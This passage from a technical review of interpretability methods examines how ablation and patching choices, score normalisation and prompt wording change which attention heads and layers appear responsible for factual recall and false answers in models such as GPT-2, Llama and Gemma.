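There are also reasons to doubt the numbers. There are 12,870 ways to choose eight heads from 16, and the paper describes testing every combination 50 times, but it reports a total of just over 3,000 trials. One figure caption gives every even head a success rate of 100% when used alone, which contradicts the zero reported for single heads. The repetitions add little evidence, because the model answered the same question each time with random sampling turned off. Sandoval also tried four other pairs of numbers. The error appeared in only one, 10.9 against 10.11, and the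 repair failed on that pair.

Patching all of layer 10 made the model produce gibberish, so the zero does not show that the layer is unimportant. The two formats have different lengths, and Sandoval copied activations only at the positions that both prompts had. A full-layer patch may well have put the activations for one word at the position of another. The attention-only patch replaced less and could have disrupted the model less. The score for "the layer" on this error therefore depends on whether the term means the whole layer (0%) or only its attention (100%).

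### A head that nearly matches its layer

The opposite result comes from Guo, Du and Chen (2026), in *Beyond Importance*, a different team from the Guo, Mao and Guo who studied LLaDA-8B. They tested GPT-2 small on CounterFact by replacing a component's output at the last position with its output on another prompt, chosen to be similar in how confidently the model answers. They did this for 500 pairs of prompts and summarised the effect in an index borrowed from Sobol's method of sensitivity analysis:

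$$ST_{\text{swap}} = \frac{\text{average of } (Y - Y_{\text{swap}})^2}{2\,\text{Var}(Y)}$$

$Y$ is the logit difference between the right answer and a false one, and $Y_{\text{swap}}$ is its value after the swap. The index is 0 if the swap never changes the logit difference, and 1 if it changes it as much as switching to an unrelated prompt would, because the average squared gap between two independent draws is twice the variance.

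L9H8, the head that Lv and colleagues had linked to capitals, had the highest score of the 36 heads in layers 9 to 11, at 0.041. This means a typical swap of L9H8 moved the logit difference by about 0.29 standard deviations. The whole attention part of layer 9 scored 0.044, or about 0.30 standard deviations. The two scores are close, and the head's score falls within the layer's confidence interval of 0.036 to 0.052.

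The squared effects of individual heads do not generally add up to the layer's squared effect, so the 93% figure for L9H8 is not its share of the layer's effect. If two heads each raise the logit difference by 1, each has a squared effect of 1, but together they have a squared effect of 4. If one raises it by 1 and the other lowers it by 1, their joint effect is 0. The squares add only when the heads' effects are unrelated across prompts. The other eleven heads in layer 9 might have little effect, or they might have sizeable effects that largely cancel. Swapping those eleven together while leaving L9H8 alone would test this directly.

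The same paper has much larger numbers for late MLP blocks and late attention, 0.57 and 0.17, which could easily pass for evidence that layers matter more than heads. They measure something else. The block with the highest index was the MLP block in layer 0, at 0.181, and Guo and colleagues wanted to know how its effect reaches the output. They swapped its output as before, then held late components at their clean values and calculated how much of the damage this prevented:

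$$1 - \frac{\text{average of } (Y - Y_{\text{swap and hold}})^2}{\text{average of } (Y - Y_{\text{swap}})^2}$$

Holding both the late attention and the late MLP blocks fixed prevented 82% of the damage, measured in squared terms. Of this, 57 percentage points were attributed to the late MLP blocks alone, 17 to late attention alone and the remaining 8 to both. These figures are shares of another block's effect that pass through the late layers, while 0.041 is the effect of swapping L9H8 itself, so they can't be compared directly. On the swap index, after reweighting for differences between the paired prompts, the highest-ranked late MLP block scored 0.030, below the 0.045 for layer 9's attention. Late MLP blocks can therefore be the main route for an early signal even if no single one is especially sensitive to a swap.

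Guo and colleagues also kept a few blocks and set all the others to zero at the last position. With only the layer 0 MLP block and layer 9's attention, GPT-2 small kept 78.5% of its usual logit difference. Adding the next two blocks in the ranking reduced this to 50.2%, and keeping eight blocks raised it to 76.4%. The two added blocks may push the output away from the right answer, since a squared index doesn't show whether a block helps or hurts. They may also help only in combination with blocks that the experiment had set to zero.

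## How the choice of intervention changes the answer

Guo and colleagues preserved 78.5% of GPT-2 small's logit difference by keeping two blocks chosen from a ranking based on swaps. When they instead kept the two blocks that zero ablation ranked highest, they preserved only 26.4%. The model and prompts were the same, so the gap came entirely from how they had scored the blocks.

Some disagreement about where factual recall happens comes from differences in how researchers intervene on the model. They choose what to replace an activation with, where to replace it, how many layers to change at once and how to score the result, and each choice can change which part of the network looks important.

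### What replaces the missing output

Removing a component can damage an answer in two ways, which Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of what the component had computed about the prompt. Spoofing is the harm done by whatever replaces the component's output. If a head's output on "The Colosseum is in" replaces its output on "The Eiffel Tower is in", later layers lose information about the tower and receive misleading information about the Colosseum. Replacing the output with a vector of zeros can also do harm, because later layers may never have received one in training.

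Li and Janson want to measure deletion alone. Their method, optimal ablation, replaces the component's output with one constant vector for all prompts, chosen by gradient descent to disturb the model as little as possible:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x\big[\text{loss}(M_a(x),\, M(x))\big]$$

$M(x)$ is the model's normal output on prompt $x$, and $M_a(x)$ is its output with the component fixed at $a$. The constant $a$ carries no information about any particular prompt. If zero, mean or resampled ablation does more damage than fixing the component at $a$, the extra damage must come from spoofing.

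One comparison of intervention methods used single heads and MLP blocks in GPT-2 small, on the task of choosing between two names. The reference method was counterfactual ablation, which replaces a component's output with its output on the same sentence with different names.

| Replacement | Agreement with the counterfactual ranking | Damage to the median component's task, relative to optimal ablation |
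|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.590 | 9.0 times |
| Mean over prompts | 0.825 | 3.0 times |
| Output on a random other prompt | 0.828 | 5.6 times |
| Optimal constant | 0.907 | 1 |
| Counterfactual | 1 | 1.1 times |

For finding a location, the rankings matter more than the amount of damage, because a method that exaggerated every effect equally would still rank the components correctly. Zero ablation, at 0.590, gives a noticeably different order from the counterfactual ranking, but that ranking is only one reasonable standard among others.

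*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains that a head's output consists of an average plus a variation that depends on the prompt. Zero ablation also removes the average, while mean ablation removes only the variation. Suppose a head raises every city's logit by 2 and the correct city's by 1 more. If the answer is "Paris", zero ablation lowers its logit by 3, while mean ablation, using an average over prompts about many landmarks, lowers it by about 1. Both reduce the lead of "Paris" over "Rome" by about 1, so the two methods can disagree on one measure and agree on another.

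Zero ablation and mean ablation often give similar results in newer models. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that removing five heads from Llama-3.1-8B cut its score on school mathematics problems by 40.6% with zero ablation and 36.3% with mean ablation. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) removed whole circuits from five models of two to four billion parameters and found a correlation of 0.97 between the accuracy drops from the two methods.

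The choice between replacing activations with zero and replacing them with their average may matter more in GPT-2 than in other models. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) tested individual units on grammar and found that the correlation between the results of the two methods was at least 0.988 for most models but 0.541 for GPT-2. The models with high correlations had average activations very close to zero, so the two replacements were almost the same vector, while GPT-2's averages were often far from zero. This affects research on factual recall because much of the head-level evidence comes from GPT-2 small.

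A small forum study from May 2026 found that the choice of intervention could reverse the sign of a head's effect. The experimenter trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks the residual stream into separate features, on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Zeroing one head in that layer reduced a feature for repeated words by 57%, but replacing the head's output with its average increased the feature by 7%. The two methods agreed on a different head, where each reduced a second feature by about 30%. The study covers one model, one layer and artificial copying prompts, and its effect sizes come from a single run.

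### When false information is the point

Guo and colleagues treat the harm from false information as evidence. If a swap damages the answer more than zeroing does, they conclude that the component carries content that later layers use. Li and Janson instead try to remove the harm from false information.

On factual prompts, the measured importance of the layer 0 MLP block in GPT-2 small depends heavily on the method used. Among the model's 24 attention and MLP blocks, it ranked first by swaps, ninth by zero ablation and eleventh by direct logit attribution. Swapping did 2.3 times as much damage as zero ablation, on a squared measure, and also more than mean ablation.

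In one example, the prompt "Yahoo! Tech is owned by" received the block's output from "Cologne Carnival can be found in". The right answer, "Yahoo", fell from first place to 95th. To find out what the block had carried, Guo and colleagues varied what the two prompts shared:

| | Different subject and relation | Same relation | Same subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap index, layer 0 MLP block | 0.214 | 0.081 | 0.172 |
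| Swap index, layer 9 attention | 0.067 | little change | 0.014 |

The early block mainly carries information about the relation, and the later attention carries information about the subject. A simple explanation for the early block's role is that the swaps were made at the prompt's last token, where an MLP block in layer 0 works largely on the last word. Swapping its output may therefore amount to swapping "by" for "in". The block would then be important for these prompts without storing facts about Yahoo.

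Swapping is therefore suited to finding out what information a component carries, and optimal ablation to measuring how well the model could do without it.

### How to corrupt the subject

The original causal tracing added random noise to the subject's embeddings. Zhang and Nanda repeated the test of MLP blocks in GPT-2 XL with 145 pairs of prompts, replacing the subject with another of the same length. With replacement, the clear peak that noise produced around layer 16 was no longer prominent. Across window sizes, noise produced peaks two to five times as high as replacement did.

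They found that replacement gave the sharper peak on some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J. They also found signs that noise disrupts a model's normal operation, though they don't claim that the noise results are false. In GPT-2 small, the heads that copy the right name in the name-choosing task normally give it 58% of their attention. After noise, these heads gave 26% to the right name and 21% to the wrong one. Restoring the earlier heads that guide them brought back the whole logit difference after a replacement, but only 49% of it after noise.

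Li and Janson also repeated causal tracing in GPT-2 XL, but replaced the subject's embeddings with a trained constant. They trained it on 60% of the prompts to keep the answer as likely as possible when the tested component was restored, and measured the effects on the other 40%. Except in the first row, the figures are shares of the lost probability that a restoration recovered:

| | Noise | Trained constant |
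|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer after corruption (30.6% before) | 12.3% | 8.7% |
| Best window of five attention layers, last token of the prompt | 20.2% | 42.6% (layers 30–34) |
| Average for attention windows centred on layers 15–23, same token | 7.0% | 1.7% |
| Five MLP blocks, all subject tokens | 33.8% | 35.2% |
| Five MLP blocks, last subject token only | 19.3% | 11.1% |

The best attention window had about three times the effect of the middle windows with noise, and 25 times with the trained constant. Training could have favoured the tested components, but that would not easily explain why the middle layers' effect fell. The best window's location barely changed, since the original tracing had also found a late attention peak at the last token, in layers 28 to 37.

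The improved contrast also made the effects of single layers visible. Attention layers 30, 32 and 34 each recovered more than 8% alone, much more than the other attention layers. A window covering layers 30 to 34 could not have shown this alternating pattern.

The results for MLP blocks weaken the layer view's claim that early recall is concentrated at the subject's last token. With the trained constant, restoring that token alone recovered less than a third of what restoring all the subject's tokens did. Zhang and Nanda found that this result also depends on the measure. With replaced subjects, the last subject token had 4.33 times the effect of the middle ones when scored by probability, but 1.22 times when scored by logit difference. With noise and logit difference, it had 0.77 times the effect of the middle ones.

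### Before or after the output projection

A programming choice can cause a head ablation to remove something other than the head. In GPT-2 small, the concatenated outputs of a layer's 12 heads form a vector of 768 entries, 64 per head. The output projection produces another vector of 768 entries, so it is easy to zero a block of 64 in the wrong vector.

In the layer equation, the attention output is $\sum_h a^h$, where each $a^h$ already has 768 entries. Let $P_k$ be the matrix that keeps the $k$th block of 64 entries and sets the rest to zero. The two interventions leave

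$$\text{before the projection: } \sum_{h \ne k} a^h \qquad\qquad \text{after it: } \Big(\sum_h a^h\Big)(I - P_k)$$

The first intervention removes only head $k$. The second keeps 704 of the 768 entries in that head's output and also deletes 64 entries from the output of every other head.

Suppose a layer has two heads, each producing one number before the output projection. After the projection, head A writes (1, 2) to the residual stream and head B writes (3, −1), so the layer writes (4, 1). Removing A should leave (3, −1), but zeroing the first entry after the projection leaves (0, 1), which is neither head's output.

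Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found this mistake in existing code and measured its consequences in GPT-2 small. The task was to continue a repeated list of four words, which tests copying and not factual recall. Across all 144 heads, the effects measured by the wrong and right methods had a correlation of 0.057, and the two methods' lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. In DistilGPT2, a smaller related model, the correlation was 0.001.

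The mistake affects only claims about heads. Zeroing the whole attention output before the projection has the same effect as zeroing it afterward, apart from any bias term, so the same code could produce a correct layer-level result but a meaningless ranking of heads.

### Scores that cannot move, and heads chosen at random

Huang also tested whether accuracy can measure the damage from an ablation. GPT-2 small answered 99.5% of the copying prompts correctly and 0% of a set of addition problems. At 0%, accuracy can't fall further. Near 100%, removing a head can make the right answer much less likely without changing which word ranks first. The right answer's log probability can still change in both cases.

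Factual prompts can have the same problem. In experiments by Lv and colleagues, GPT-2 small gave the right capital an average probability of only 5.53%, so measuring accuracy could easily have missed heads that raise that probability.

Huang chose the five heads with the largest effects on half of the copying prompts and tested them on the other half. Removing one of them lowered the right word's log-probability by 0.412 on average, which cuts its probability by about a third. The average drop was 0.029 for random sets of five heads and 0.051 for random sets drawn from the same layers as the chosen heads. None of 1,000 random sets of either type had as large an effect as the chosen heads.

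The evidence that these heads were specific to copying was weaker. Removing them affected copying more than addition, but about 8% of random sets showed at least as large a difference, as did 27% in a larger rerun. Four of the five heads are in the first two layers, where removing a head can disturb almost anything the model does. Huang used only zero ablation, so some of the damage may be spoofing.

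### Windows of several layers

Zhang and Nanda compared the effect of restoring a window of MLP layers together, as causal tracing does, with the sum of the effects of restoring each layer separately. In GPT-2 XL, with noise as the corruption and probability as the metric, as in the original experiment, the peak effect was 1.40 times the sum for windows of three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten.

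Measuring effects in probability can produce such an excess even when the layers don't interact. Suppose the corrupted run gives "Seattle" a probability of 5%, and restoring any one of five blocks raises its logit by 0.5, whether or not the others are restored. Restoring one block raises the probability to 8.0%, a gain of 3 points. Restoring all five raises it to 39.1%, a gain of 34 points, which is more than twice the sum of the single gains.

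This can't be the whole explanation, because Zhang and Nanda typically found an excess of at least 20% with logit difference as well. They suggest two further causes. First, when a researcher restores only layer 13, the MLP block in layer 14 still reads a partly corrupted stream and adds a corrupted output. Restoring layers 13 to 17 together prevents this. Second, several layers may together perform a computation that none can complete alone.

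An excess over the sum is therefore not enough to show that the layers in a window cooperate.

### Why late layers always recover the answer

Replacing the residual stream at the last token is especially easy to misread, because the stream is cumulative. If a researcher restores the clean stream at the last position $T$ after layer $k$, the final stream is

$$x_T^L = x_T^k + \sum_{\ell=k+1}^{L}\Big(\sum_h a_T^{\ell,h} + m_T^\ell\Big)$$

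where $x_T^k$ is clean and $L$ is the last layer. The remaining terms differ from their clean values only if later heads bring in corrupted information from earlier positions. As $k$ rises there are fewer chances for this, and at $k = L$ there are none. The model's output is then exactly the clean one, so recovery is 1. It would be 1 even if the last ten layers did nothing.

A sweep can also look the same whether or not late layers compute the answer. Consider two imaginary models with 24 layers:

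| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| MLP blocks in layers 2–6, at the subject | turn "Eiffel Tower" into "Paris" | do nothing relevant |
| Attention in layer 12 | moves "Paris" to the last token | moves "Eiffel Tower" to the last token |
| MLP blocks in layers 20–23, at the last token | do nothing relevant | turn "Eiffel Tower" into "Paris" |
| Recovery after layers 1–11 | 0 | 0 |
| Recovery after layers 12–24 | 1 | 1 |

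In model B, restoring the stream after layer 12 is enough because the later MLP blocks receive the tower's name and compute the answer as usual. The curve therefore shows when enough information, in whatever form, reached the last token. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) interprets early recovery in the same way. Restoring only the outputs of the MLP blocks in layers 20 to 23 could distinguish the models, because it would recover the answer in B and have no effect in A.

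Replacing the residual stream at every position is even less informative, as the TabPFN result showed. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (2026) reports the same for two small language models, where patching any layer reproduced the other prompt's output exactly.

Patching the residual stream with activations from another run can have a much larger effect than patching a single component that writes to it. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studied prompts that tell a model not to use a certain word. When the model had obeyed, replacing the last layer's stream with the stream from a run without the instruction raised the word's probability by 0.38. Replacing any single layer's attention output changed the probability by at most 0.10. The late stream therefore contained the instruction's effect, though no single attention layer produced all of it.

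Blocking attention in later layers can show whether information is still arriving from other tokens. In *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* (2026), zeroing all attention from layer 17 onwards left accuracy on three-digit addition almost unchanged, while starting at layer 16 or earlier destroyed it. In GPT-2 XL, Li and Janson replaced later attention outputs at the last token with trained constants, which hardly changed the model's predictions when they started from about layer 35 of 48. Any computation the prediction still needs after that layer must happen mostly in the last token's MLP blocks, and testing whether those blocks contribute requires intervening on them.

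### Checks for a head claim and a layer claim

Someone who claims that a particular head carries a fact needs to show at least the following:

- The code removes the head before the output projection. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) includes a useful partial test: it removes heads in several different orders, and all the orders must give the same score once no heads are left.
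- The effect survives a second replacement value, preferably one taken from a matched prompt, and appears in a continuous score such as logit difference.
- The effect holds on prompts that played no part in choosing the head, and exceeds that of random heads from the same layer. Random heads from anywhere in the network are a weaker comparison, because early heads tend to do more general damage.
- Removing the head harms recall more than it harms unrelated tasks.

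Many circuits would fail the last check. Li and Subramani compared removing a task's own circuit of heads and MLP blocks with removing another task's circuit. Removing the task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more, or 5.4 points more when they used a second method of finding circuits. The circuits that the two methods found for the same task shared, on average, only 23% of their combined components, whereas the first method's circuits for two different tasks shared 56%.

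A claim about a layer needs some different checks:

- The researcher states whether the patch replaced the stream, the layer's own output, or only its attention or MLP part. For a claim that the layer computes something, the patch has to replace what the layer adds.
- Results for single layers accompany those for windows. If a patch works only when the researcher also restores an earlier stream, the report gives the effect of that restoration alone, as *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* does.
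- The test covers all the subject's tokens as well as the last one, and uses more than one way of corrupting them.
- The layer stays roughly the same when the wording changes. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the Eiffel Tower's link to Paris to layer 16 with "is in the middle of", layer 12 with "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of" and layer 20 with "remains the most iconic structure in". Three prompts are too few to estimate how common such shifts are, but they are enough to rule out naming a single layer on the basis of one sentence.

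## Why the leading heads change from one prompt to the next

Changing a prompt can alter the ranking of attention heads, just as it moved the traced layer for the Eiffel Tower. In *Hijacking Hallucination*, a student report from the University of Galway, Anayo-Ezikeoha (2026) looked for the heads behind false answers in GPT-2 medium, a 2019 model with 24 layers of 16 heads. The model preferred a false answer on 39 of 50 TruthfulQA questions. Anayo-Ezikeoha chose five of these errors and compared the heads that mattered most for each.

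The five questions were whether people are left-brained or right-brained, whether Mother Teresa was alive when she was canonised, whether a uterus can grow back after a hysterectomy, whether a single question can identify a psychopath, and "Are you conscious?" Each had a clean prompt and a corrupted one. For the left-brain question, the clean prompt asked whether there is a distinction between left-brained and right-brained thinkers, and the corrupted one asked whether there is a strong scientific consensus that people are one or the other. The score was the logit of "No" minus the logit of "Yes", except on the consciousness question, where "I" replaced "No".

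On the brain question, patching the clean residual stream into the final token gave a recovery close to 1.0 in the last few layers, as a cumulative stream must. No single head came near that. The best, L12H7, had a recovery of 0.336 and the next, L13H1, had 0.191, followed by a long tail of small effects, some of them negative. Anayo-Ezikeoha repeated the head sweep on the other four questions and listed the 15 heads with the largest effects for each, ignoring sign. The rank correlations in the table cover all 384 heads, with 1 meaning the same order, −1 the reverse order and 0 no relation:

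| Questions compared | Heads in both top-15 lists | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Brain and Mother Teresa | 5 | 0.042 |
| Brain and psychopath | 3 | −0.029 |
| Mother Teresa and psychopath | 7 | 0.386 |
| Hysterectomy and Mother Teresa | 3 | −0.310 |
| Hysterectomy and psychopath | 6 | −0.374 |
| Consciousness and each of the others | 2–4 | about 0 |

No head appeared in all five lists, but some combination of L12H5, L12H7 and L16H8 appeared in the lists for the brain, Mother Teresa and psychopath questions. Anayo-Ezikeoha concludes that the questions share part of a mechanism but not a single "hallucination head".

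The experiment is weak evidence because it covers only five hand-picked questions in one old model, with one pair of prompts each, and the questions differ in both topic and wording. The overlap is also larger than it looks, since two random lists of 15 heads out of 384 would share only 0.6 heads on average. The rank correlations depend mostly on the hundreds of heads that barely affect the answer, so the brain and Mother Teresa questions can share five leading heads and still have a correlation near zero.

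### What a small gap does to the scores

Anayo-Ezikeoha blames some of the odd results on numerical instability. Recovery is calculated by dividing by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs, so a small gap can make the scores unstable. The gap was −0.569 on the brain question but only −0.056 on the Mother Teresa question, where some recoveries exceeded 2.7 in absolute value. Anayo-Ezikeoha therefore calls the Mother Teresa scores unreliable, but later contradicts this by listing the question among those with the "largest and most stable" gaps, and uses its correlation of 0.386 as the main evidence for shared heads.

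The student report does not work out what a small gap does to a ranking, but the arithmetic is short. Every head's effect on a given prompt pair has the same divisor. Take three invented heads:

| Head | Change in logit difference | Recovery if the gap is −0.5 | Recovery if the gap is −0.05 | Recovery if the gap is +0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.20 | 0.4 | 4 | −0.4 |
| B | −0.10 | 0.2 | 2 | −0.2 |
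| C | +0.05 | −0.1 | −1 | 0.1 |

Dividing by a gap ten times smaller makes every score ten times larger but does not change the heads' ranking, so the tiny gap on the Mother Teresa question cannot explain why its ranking agrees or disagrees with any other. The heads' effects on that question were also ordinary in size. A recovery of 2.7 with a gap of 0.056 is a change of about 0.15 in the logit difference, compared with about 0.19 for L12H7 on the brain question.

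A gap of the opposite sign, however, reverses the whole order, which might explain the two negative correlations. The Mother Teresa and psychopath rankings agree with each other, and both run opposite to the hysterectomy ranking. This would happen if the same heads pushed the same way on all three questions and only the hysterectomy gap had a different sign. The hysterectomy and psychopath questions also share six leading heads, which fits this explanation because those lists ignore sign. Anayo-Ezikeoha excluded the hysterectomy question from the evidence for a shared mechanism without measuring its gap on the first answer token, so this explanation remains a guess, though a single subtraction could check it.

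The gap on the brain question is negative, which means that the clean prompt favoured "No" less than the corrupted prompt did. "No" is the true answer to both versions, so patching in L12H7 from the clean run pushed the model towards the false answer. A recovery of 1 here restores the clean run's less truthful behaviour, although Anayo-Ezikeoha describes it as restoring truthful behaviour. The top-ranked heads respond to the change of wording and may have little to do with why the model gets the question wrong.

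The gap between the two runs can be small even on questions chosen because the model is confidently wrong about them. On the Mother Teresa question, the false answer as a whole had a log-probability 20 units higher than the true one. If the model is just as wrong on both versions of a question, there is little difference between the runs for a patch to restore.

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, met the same inflation on a larger scale. They measured how badly a circuit reproduces the full model on each prompt:

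$$U = \left|\,1 - \frac{Q_{\text{circuit}}}{Q_{\text{full}}}\,\right|$$

where $Q$ is the change in the answer's score between the corrupted and clean prompts. On one prompt about subject–verb agreement, a circuit with 31 connections had an error of 0.267, and adding more connections drove the error up to around 80. Such extreme values came mostly from prompts on which $Q_{\text{full}}$ was close to zero. Without the division, the error tended to be smaller on those prompts.

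Wu and colleagues also found one way that weak effects might actually change the ranking of components. When $Q_{\text{full}}$ was large, a few connections supplied most of the total score, but when it was small, the scores were more even. Rankings should change more easily when scores are closer, although they did not test this for heads. Comparisons between prompts would be safer if researchers reported raw changes in logit difference, stated the sign of each gap, and matched prompts on the size of the gap.

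### Stable circuits with unstable heads

Much larger experiments seem at first to contradict the Galway result. Li and Subramani examined 1,000 examples of each of six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, choosing between names, multiple-choice questions about colours in a passage, and two sets of school science questions. For every example they scored all the heads and MLP blocks and kept the top 10% as that example's circuit, $C_i$. The task's circuit, $S$, consisted of components that appeared in at least half of these. Reuse is the average share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit:

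$$\text{reuse} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|S \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

Its median was 88.6% for heads and MLP blocks, but only 3.9% when they applied the same procedure to individual MLP neurons.

The leading heads can change even when reuse is high, partly because many of the reused components are MLP blocks. Gemma 2 2B has 208 heads and 26 MLP blocks, so its top 10% contains 24 components. On the harder science questions, an average of 20 of these were MLP blocks. If the same 20 blocks appeared every time, reuse would be at least 83%, even if the other four components were different heads on every question. MLP blocks made up 93.5% and 98.5% of the task circuits in the two Gemma models.

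In the Llama and Qwen models, heads made up about half or more of each circuit, so MLP blocks can't account for all the stability there. But the counts for Llama-3.2-3B imply that the heads still changed a fair amount from question to question. In the easier science set, the circuit for an average question contained 51 heads, while the circuit for the whole task contained about 37. At least 14 of the 51 heads, more than a quarter, therefore appeared in the circuits of fewer than half of the questions.

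The reuse measure also doesn't account for rank. In Llama-3.2-3B the top 10% has 70 places, so a head that ranks first on one question and sixtieth on the next counts as fully reused. Measured reuse depends, too, on how many examples a component must appear in. Mean reuse was 60.8% when Li and Subramani required a component to appear in 85% of examples instead of half, and 38.5% when they required it to appear in all of them. Anayo-Ezikeoha applied this strictest standard by looking for a head that appeared in all five lists, and each list covered only the top 4% of heads.

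The figure for neurons suggests that an MLP block can appear in every circuit and still do different work on different prompts, because different neurons inside it can respond to each example. Heads that recur across tasks may also be uninformative about factual recall. In Llama-3.2-3B, only three heads belonged to the circuits of all six tasks, and the attention patterns of two of them don't suggest that they store facts. L4H10 placed 76% of its attention on the marker at the start of the text, and L15H18 attended to the digits in addition problems and to the names in the name-choosing task.

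Some of the instability comes from the scoring method rather than the prompt. Li and Subramani used two scoring methods that found quite different circuits for the same task. The methods often disagreed even on a single example, with an average rank correlation of 0.36 between their scores. A researcher who changes both the prompt and the method therefore can't tell which one changed the list of leading heads.

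None of the six tasks isolates factual recall. The science questions come closest, but their corrupted prompts only rearrange the answer options so that the correct letter changes. The procedure therefore finds components that track the position of the correct option, and can miss those that retrieve the scientific facts. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) provides evidence closer to factual recall, from passages that models had memorised in training. The most important 20% of heads overlapped strongly between passages from the same domain and less between domains, and both tendencies grew with model size. This is some evidence that the important heads are stable for memorised material, but the highest-ranked heads within that 20% could still differ from one passage to the next.

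### Prompts that use different routes

The leading heads may change because the model processes the two prompts differently. Wu and colleagues tested this by keeping the task fixed and varying the template, the sentence frame that holds the changing words. They identified a circuit for each of 1,000 subject–verb agreement prompts separately in GPT-2 small. The templates fell into two groups that shared almost no connections, although circuits within each group overlapped substantially. The full rankings of connections formed the same two clusters, so the split did not come from the researchers' cutoff for which connections counted as important.

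They found that circuits also depended on the template in Pythia-160M, and in tasks that involved choosing names and comparing numbers. This is a problem for any study that averages scores over mixed prompts. If half of the templates rely on head X and the other half on head Y, averaging gives both heads a middling score, which describes neither half correctly. When Wu and colleagues patched a circuit found on one prompt to encourage plural verbs on another, the model favoured singular verbs instead.

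Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, found that even a head that appears on every list can operate differently from one prompt to the next. Their method explains why a head attends from one token to another:

1. Split the residual stream at the two tokens into the outputs of earlier components.
2. Split each output again, along the directions to which the head's queries and keys respond.
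3. Remove the pieces that contribute most to the attention weight, one at a time, until the weight falls below a threshold.

The removed pieces are the signals that direct the head's attention. Repeating the procedure for the earlier heads that produced these signals gives a circuit for that one prompt. The procedure needs no corrupted prompt, so a small or reversed gap cannot affect the result.

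Franco and colleagues applied this to name-choosing prompts with two name orders and 15 wordings. In GPT-2 small, the circuits split cleanly by name order, with no clear grouping by wording. In Pythia-160M, they formed more groups, which were smaller and followed the wording. A set of prompts that produces similar circuits in one model may therefore produce several different groups of circuits in another.

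In GPT-2 small, L9H9 copies the right name to the end of the prompt. It is active whether that name comes first or second in the pair of names, but it receives very different signals in the two cases. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair. L8H6 writes a matching signal at "to", which leads L9H9 to attend to "Kelly". When the right name comes first, this marker would pick out the wrong person, and L9H9 relies instead on more general cues about repeated structure. Studying only the last step would therefore miss that the two orders appear to use different mechanisms one step earlier.

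The descriptions of these signals are tentative, because a language model wrote and judged them, and only 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small passed the interpretability test. The grouping of circuits did not depend on the descriptions.

The answers in agreement, name choosing and number comparison come from the prompt or from grammar and number order, so none of these tasks tests factual recall. Franco and colleagues did trace one factual prompt, "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Gemma-2 2B completes with "Austin". An MLP block in layer 17 writes a signal at the final token that makes L18H5 attend to geographic associations, and L18H5 then carries "Austin" from "Dallas" to the final token. They did not compare this with other wordings or other states. Their method also does not trace what causes MLP blocks to write a signal, which is a serious limitation if MLP blocks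 retrieve the fact.

There is less evidence for factual recall, and it points to a milder effect. When Lv and colleagues reworded their capital prompts, the two main heads in GPT-2 small remained important and others gained influence. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) reports that GPT-2's leading heads still favoured the same answer after a change to the false premise. Researchers who study retrieval heads allow for large differences between prompts. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) counts a head in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as a retrieval head for a task, such as naming capitals, if it retrieves the right answer on more than 10% of prompts in a given style. Two heads could therefore both qualify even if they never retrieve the capital of the same country.

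Testing this explanation requires varying the fact and the wording separately. A researcher could take 20 countries and five wordings, rank the heads on all 100 prompts, and compare the rankings in pairs. If wording determines the route, the rankings should be more similar for different countries in the same wording than for the same country in different wordings. If the fact matters more, the reverse should hold. Anayo-Ezikeoha's experiment could not separate the two, because each question had only one clean wording.

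### Equivalent parts that the search picks arbitrarily

Two lists can also differ even when the model works the same way. Many search methods start with the whole network and remove each connection whose removal changes the output by less than some threshold. Suppose connections A and B can substitute for each other and the threshold is 0.001. In one sample of prompts, removing A changes the output by 0.0009, so the search discards A and then has to keep B. In another sample, removing A changes the output by 0.0011, so the search keeps A and can discard B, which produces a different circuit.

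Bayat Makou and colleagues measured how much a circuit changes with the prompts by running the same search three times, each time on fresh prompts of the same kind. In their main task, the prompt gives a string of unrelated words and starts to repeat it, and the model must supply the next word. In Pythia-1.4B, between 21% and 27% of the connections appeared in all three circuits, compared with 68% to 73% in the much smaller Pythia-70M. But each circuit worked almost equally well on the prompts from the other searches, where its accuracy was 99.0% to 101.7% of its accuracy on its own prompts.

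The words came from four frequency bands and a mixed control set, and some connections appeared in the circuits for only one of these five conditions. Between 75% and 93% of these connections involved attention, and only about 1% turned up in all three searches. Adding the condition-specific connections to those common to all conditions raised accuracy, but the gain on the other conditions was 81% to 97% as large as the gain on their own. The connections that looked specialised for rare words were therefore mostly general-purpose ones that happened to be kept in one search.

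Looking only for heads that appear in every list is therefore a poor test for a shared mechanism. In Pythia-1.4B, the connections common to all five conditions preserved only 13.7% of the full circuit's accuracy, whereas those found in at least three of the five preserved nearly all of it. So finding no head common to all five Galway questions is weak evidence against a shared mechanism.

However, these results concern connections, and a head can stay in a circuit while the search swaps its connections. In Pythia-1.4B, all 25 heads with the attention pattern expected for copying were in the part that every condition shared. Arbitrary choices by the search may therefore explain changes among minor heads better than changes among the leading ones. Self-repair, which varies between prompts, could affect the leading heads more.

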